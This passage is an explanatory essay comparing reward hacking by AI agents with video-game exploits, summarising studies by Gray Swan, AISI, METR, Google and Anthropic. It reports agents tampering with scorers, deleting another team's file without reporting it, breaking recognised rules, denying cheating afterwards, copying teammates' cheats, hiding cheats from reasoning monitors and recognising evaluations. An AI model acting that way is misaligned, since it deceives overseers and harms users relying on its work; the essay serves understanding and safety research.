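| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 models (Google) | 8.0–19.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Four models that anyone can download | 16.6–44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

Gray Swan counted three kinds of behaviour as cheating: tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary the agent shouldn't cross. In one run, an agent had to free up space in a storage area that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting this. The deletion freed up space, as requested, but in a way nobody wanted.

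The small differences in the table don't mean much. Claude Opus 5.5's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1.2% to 7.8%. Like a karma total, an average over 25 scenarios also hides how the bad behavior is distributed. A model that cheats every time in one scenario and never in the others scores 4%, and so does a model that cheats 4% of the time in all of them. A customer could use the first model safely by keeping it away from one kind of task, but that wouldn't work for the second.

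The large differences are more informative. All these agents faced the same loopholes, but some used them dozens of times more often than others. Models from the same company can also differ a lot, as Gemini 3.8 Flash and the Gemini 4 models do. So the existence of a loophole doesn't determine whether an agent will exploit it, just as not every *Fallout 3* player used the beggars to farm karma.

### When the honest route is hard

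The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for cheating in its own tests of hacking skill, in which a model attacks a simulated computer system to find a hidden string of characters. AISI counted a model as cheating when it went outside the task's scope or did something the rules explicitly prohibited. None of the instructions encouraged cheating.

All five models cheated in some runs. *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese news report on the study, gives rates from 7.8% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which tried to cheat in 67 of 475 runs. The models searched the internet for published solutions, attacked systems that weren't the target, and probed the testing software for leaked answers. AISI used another AI model to find these cases, and that model may have missed some, so the true rates could be higher. These rates can't be compared directly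 with Gray Swan's, because the tasks and the definition of cheating were different.

Some models cheated despite showing awareness of the rules. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* describes GPT-5.6 Sol raising concerns about a prohibited action and then carrying it out, while Claude Mythos Preview recognised the rules but made exceptions for itself. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that when AISI asked the models afterwards whether they had cheated, most didn't admit it.

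In one case, a configuration error had made the task impossible. The model kept trying and eventually wrote code that contacted an internet service outside AISI's systems, which set off a security alarm. Players of Richard Garriott's early games were in a similar position, since they more or less had to steal and kill to win.

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, May 2026) supports the idea that difficulty matters. It gave 13 leading models multi-step tasks with some tempting shortcuts, such as skipping a check, guessing the answer from information stored near the task, or altering the grading function. Models that almost never cheated on the standard tasks cheated more on harder versions. Thaman suggests that their training suppresses cheating only while they can reach an honest solution. If so, a low rate of cheating on easy tasks is weak evidence of how a model will behave on hard ones,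 which are the tasks people most want to hand over.

Closing simple loopholes in *Reward Hacking Benchmark* lowered the rate of cheating by 5.7 percentage points (a relative drop of 87.7%), from about 6.5% to 0.8%, and the models completed just as many tasks. Game designers had more trouble because their fixes often spoiled something players liked, which isn't a concern when stopping an agent from editing its grading function.

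### Copying a teammate's cheat

Once somebody wrote down the herbalist trick in *Ultima IV*, other players didn't have to discover it themselves. AI agents that work in teams can also see each other's work. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) tested the effects of this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents running on six leading models.

The agents had tasks with automated checks and a shared record of their teammates' submissions. When Vaid told them that any work passing the visible tests would count as accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before the record contained anything to copy. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated.

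Vaid then changed only the label on the cheat. Most agents copied the cheat even when the label said it had been rejected. In another version, an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, and 34% of the agents still cheated. This is odd if the agents were only trying to pass, since the cheat had already failed once. Perhaps they took the example as a sign of how others work in that setting and gave little weight to the outcome. The rejected submission also showed them a method they might not have thought of.

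The effect carried over when Vaid gave agents a new problem and an empty record. Of those that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen only an empty record. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

Human players seem harder to sway than AI agents. In the version of *The Great Fire* that showed how earlier players had chosen, people tended to follow the majority when a decision was ambiguous. But they weren't under pressure to pass a test, so the comparison is rough. For someone running a team of agents, Vaid's results suggest deleting a cheat from the shared record as well as refusing it, which a game company can't do when players post cheats on a fan site.

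Agents also look up answers, as players do. The US standards body NIST uses the term "solution contamination" for cases where an agent solves a test by finding information it wouldn't have in the real situation. An agent that downloads the published answer to a programming problem resembles a player who reads a guide to the trial in *Chrono Trigger*.

Some players went further and studied the scoring rules, down to the equation that unlocks dialogue in *Mass Effect 2*. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI agents that broke out of a cybersecurity test in July were trying mainly to learn how its scorer worked and secondarily to steal the answers.

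### Punishing only what shows

Game designers rarely knew why a player did something. Developers of language models have better evidence, because many models write out their reasoning before they act. In Thaman's benchmark, 72% of the runs with cheating included an explicit justification for it. An overseer who reads the reasoning can catch many of these runs.

It is tempting to go one step further and penalise the model in training whenever its reasoning mentions a shortcut. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes what happened in a small training run, not part of any product, where a penalty did reach the model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the main figures:

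- Words and phrases to do with cheating became 61% less frequent.
- Features of the solutions that usually indicate cheating became 26% more frequent.
- The share of cheats that the model didn't mention in its reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Suppose the model cheated 100 times in a batch of tasks at the start, and that real cheating then grew by 26%, as the signs of it did. About 11 of the 100 cheats at the start would have been silent, compared with about 46 of the 126 at the end. Silent cheats would have roughly quadrupled, while a monitor that searched the reasoning for suspicious words would have shown a large improvement.

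Mentions of cheating could drop without the model planning to deceive anyone. If the model takes the same shortcut in two attempts at a task but writes "I'll just hard-code the expected answer" in only one, the penalty lowers that attempt's score. Training then makes attempts like the other one more common. Google also looked at a comparable run in which the grader could no longer see the reasoning. Mentions of cheating stayed roughly constant in that run, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop. This is one small run, though, and the size of the effect may not be typical.

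Players learned the bucket trick in much the same way, because *Skyrim* penalizes only crimes that somebody sees. Bethesda's mistake did little harm, since the stolen goods are imaginary and the trick is funny. An AI developer who makes the same mistake loses a source of evidence that game designers never had.

Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, write that Google learned from the run not to penalise a model's reasoning. This keeps the reasoning informative, but when a model describes a cheat, Google has to leave the description uncorrected. It has to catch and penalise the cheat itself, so it again faces the original problem of recognising one.

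### Behaving well for the examiner

A hidden test measures character only while the people taking it don't know it is a test. Language models no longer reliably meet that condition. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that in 96% of its test cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

This isn't proof that the model behaved better because of its suspicion. A person can notice a security camera and go on doing exactly what they were doing. But it does make a good result harder to interpret, and a calculation with invented numbers shows by how much. Suppose a model never misbehaves when it suspects a test and misbehaves half the time when it doesn't. If it suspects a test in 96% of test runs, it will misbehave in

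0.04 × 0.5 = 2%

of them. If it suspects a test in only 10% of its ordinary work, it will misbehave there in

0.9 × 0.5 = 45%

of cases. A second model that misbehaves 2% of the time whatever it suspects would get the same test result. To tell them apart, AISI would need to know how the model behaves in the few runs where it suspects nothing, and 4% of the runs may be too few to show much.

Keeping test questions private doesn't remove the problem. Gray Swan does this to keep them out of training data, which stops a model from memorising the answers, but the model can still recognise the kind of test. Similarly, a player who has never read a guide to *Chrono Trigger* but has played ten other role-playing games may wonder why the camera lingers on a pendant.

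Making tests harder for models to recognize would help for a while. Developers can build tests from records of real work, or check how a model behaves in real work. Checking real work is the sounder method, but developers would discover some failures only after they had happened.

### Are agents really like players?

Most of these cases closely resemble one from a game, but the agents differ from players in ways that affect how far the lessons apply to them.

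The largest difference is that training changes the agent. A morality meter may talk someone into kicking a digital dog, but the person who gets up from the chair afterwards has the same character as before, or near enough. When training rewards an agent for cheating, the agent becomes one that cheats more. Here is a simplified version of the process. An agent solves a task honestly 50% of the time and by cheating 90% of the time, and at first it tries the cheat in only 1% of attempts. Each round of training makes each approach more common in proportion to how often it succeeds. The odds of cheating therefore grow by a factor of 0.9 ÷ 0.5 = 1.8 per round. After *n* rounds they are

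(1 ÷ 99) × 1.8ⁿ.

The agent cheats slightly more than half the time after eight rounds of training, and in over 98% of attempts after fifteen. A tester who saw it cheat once in a hundred attempts before training might have thought the problem was minor.

The change can also spread beyond the behaviour that earned the reward. *Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* reports an experiment in which a model read how an invented task would be scored and listed the commands it would run. Training GPT-4.1 on examples of cheating that did little harm raised its rate of cheating in harmful cases from 28% to 78%. Nobody has shown a similar effect in people who exploit a game's morality system, for example by repeatedly giving bottles of water to beggars.

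Training can even pass on a trait that nobody was trying to exploit. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a review by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a case from OpenAI. A reward model accidentally gave higher scores to answers that mentioned mischievous creatures such as goblins. The language models trained with it learned to mention creatures, OpenAI used some of their answers to train further models, and several models became fixated on creatures. This is more like the misplaced stroke in *Black & White* than anything players did to a karma score, because the fault was in the teacher's feedback.

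Players also know that they are playing. Many of the people Lange surveyed saved evil for a second playthrough. The *Starfield* players who used a bin to sweep a rifle along the floor probably did it more for the joke than for the rifle. An agent in training has no comparable reason to try a cheat that doesn't earn a score. Because players tried some tricks for fun, they found more than they would have by pursuing a score alone.

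Game designers want to entertain people, so they may leave an exploit in place for years if players love it or if fixing it would make the game duller. An exploit's survival is therefore poor evidence that it was hard to fix. Thaman found that simple repairs removed most of the cheating, which suggests that many loopholes in the tests for agents survived because nobody had got round to closing them.

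Finally, the famous exploits are a selected sample. People write about the bucket because it is absurd, and they rarely write about sessions in which they paid for everything. Stories about AI have the same bias. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 unverified reports of misbehaving agents from public posts. An AI classifier labelled only 217 of them (6%) as reward hacking and 43% as overeagerness, where an agent did more than its user had asked for. It rated about 79% of the incidents as negligible or minor and 3.4% as severe. These shares describe the incidents people chose to post, and they can't show how often agents misbehave because nobody counted the tasks that went well.

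Gray Swan and AISI did count all the runs, which makes their figures better evidence. But they chose the tasks, and a different 25 scenarios would have given different rates. They also had to decide what to count, which can be hard. In one example from METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), an agent with programming problems to solve wrongly assumed that the answers were stored nearby and wrote code to read them. METR counted this as reward hacking, since training may have taught the model the habit, but acknowledged that it isn't clearly cheating. Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, avoids such arguments by planting loopholes in programming tasks, so that a program can detect for certain when an agent uses one, though this method counts only the planted loopholes.

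Games are therefore better evidence about which kinds of rule have holes in them than about how often an agent will climb through.

### Cheating with permission

Knowing that it is a game may keep players from carrying their behavior into real life. Someone who bluffs at poker doesn't usually become a liar elsewhere, because the game allows bluffing. In November 2025, Anthropic published a study of reward hacking that included something close to a test of whether the same is true of a language model.

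The researchers first trained a model on documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests. They then used reinforcement learning to train it on real programming tasks from Anthropic's own training where those cheats worked. The model learned to cheat, as they expected. Around the time it began cheating successfully in more than 2% of attempts, its behaviour started to get worse on all six of the study's measures of misconduct. These covered behaviour the training had never rewarded, such as sabotaging research and cooperating with people who had malicious aims. A comparison model trained on the same tasks, but with cheating discouraged, did not get worse in this way.

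The researchers then changed the instructions the model saw during training to present cheating as acceptable. The model still cheated in more than 99% of attempts, but its misconduct on the other measures was 75–90% lower. The programming tasks and the cheats were the same in both cases, but cheating no longer went against what the model had been asked to do.

A plausible explanation is that a model learns something about its own character from what training rewards. In human writing, people who cheat when they have been told not to tend to do other bad things too, so a model rewarded for such cheating may pick up the rest of that character. If the instructions allow the shortcut, taking it isn't evidence of the model's character.

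So cheating that is framed as permitted seems to generalise less. But permission didn't reduce the cheating, and a customer who wants working code is no better off if the model had permission to fake its tests. The method limits the damage from loopholes that developers have missed, but they still need to find them. It also relies on the model treating the permission as limited to training. A model that identifies 96% of alignment evaluations as possible tests might start to treat more and more situations as games where the usual standards don't apply, and the study wasn't designed to rule this out.

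Faisal reports that Anthropic research from August 2026 again found that models which learned to cheat in training went on to misbehave in more serious ways.

### From rule lists to values

On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, the public document that describes how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI explains in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026) that the guidance now follows five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Faithfulness is the foundation. OpenAI retired much of the detailed guidance on style, arguing that more capable models need judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. It kept human oversight and firm boundaries that the values can't override.

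The history of *Ultima Online* supports this. Origin repeatedly patched its rules on murder, but players kept finding ways around them. A longer list of rules gives people more boundaries to exploit. It also leaves a model that follows the list without guidance in cases the list doesn't cover.

Yet games also had values at the top of their rules. *Ultima IV*'s virtues included Honesty and Compassion, which are at least as broad as OpenAI's five, but the game tracked them with counters, and players learned which actions changed the counters. OpenAI's models can at least read and interpret the word "honesty", which Garriott's program couldn't. But even if the document moves from rules to values, training may still reward the models according to a score. Somebody or something then has to judge whether each answer was honest or faithful, and the model will learn whatever that judge rewards.

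Telling a model about the designer's intentions isn't enough either. In one test that MIRI cites, a model cheated in 80% of attempts with the original instructions. When the instructions also asked it to solve the task "only using methods the task's designer likely intended", which is close to asking for faithfulness to human intent, it cheated in 95%. AISI's models likewise broke a rule they had recognised. They had trouble acting on what they understood, and rewriting the guidance can't fix that unless training also changes.

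OpenAI seems to accept this, since it says it is exploring ways of training models to understand why the principles matter. Anthropic's experiments with teaching reasons are somewhat encouraging. Efroni's planted loopholes could help measure progress, because researchers can use them to compare how models handle cheats that a warning names with how they handle cheats it doesn't mention. A list of rules should work well against the named cheats, so the unmentioned ones are the better test of whether teaching values helps.

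Rules still have one clear advantage, which is that people can check whether an agent followed them. Suppose a company asks an agent to repair a program so that it passes its tests. The agent could obey a narrow rule, "Don't edit the tests", and still write code that recognises the test questions and returns the expected answers. An agent faithful to human intent would do neither. The company can prevent edits, whatever the agent values, by making the test files read-only, and it can compare the files afterwards. To detect code that recognises the test questions, it has to run the program on questions the agent has never seen, or have someone read the code.
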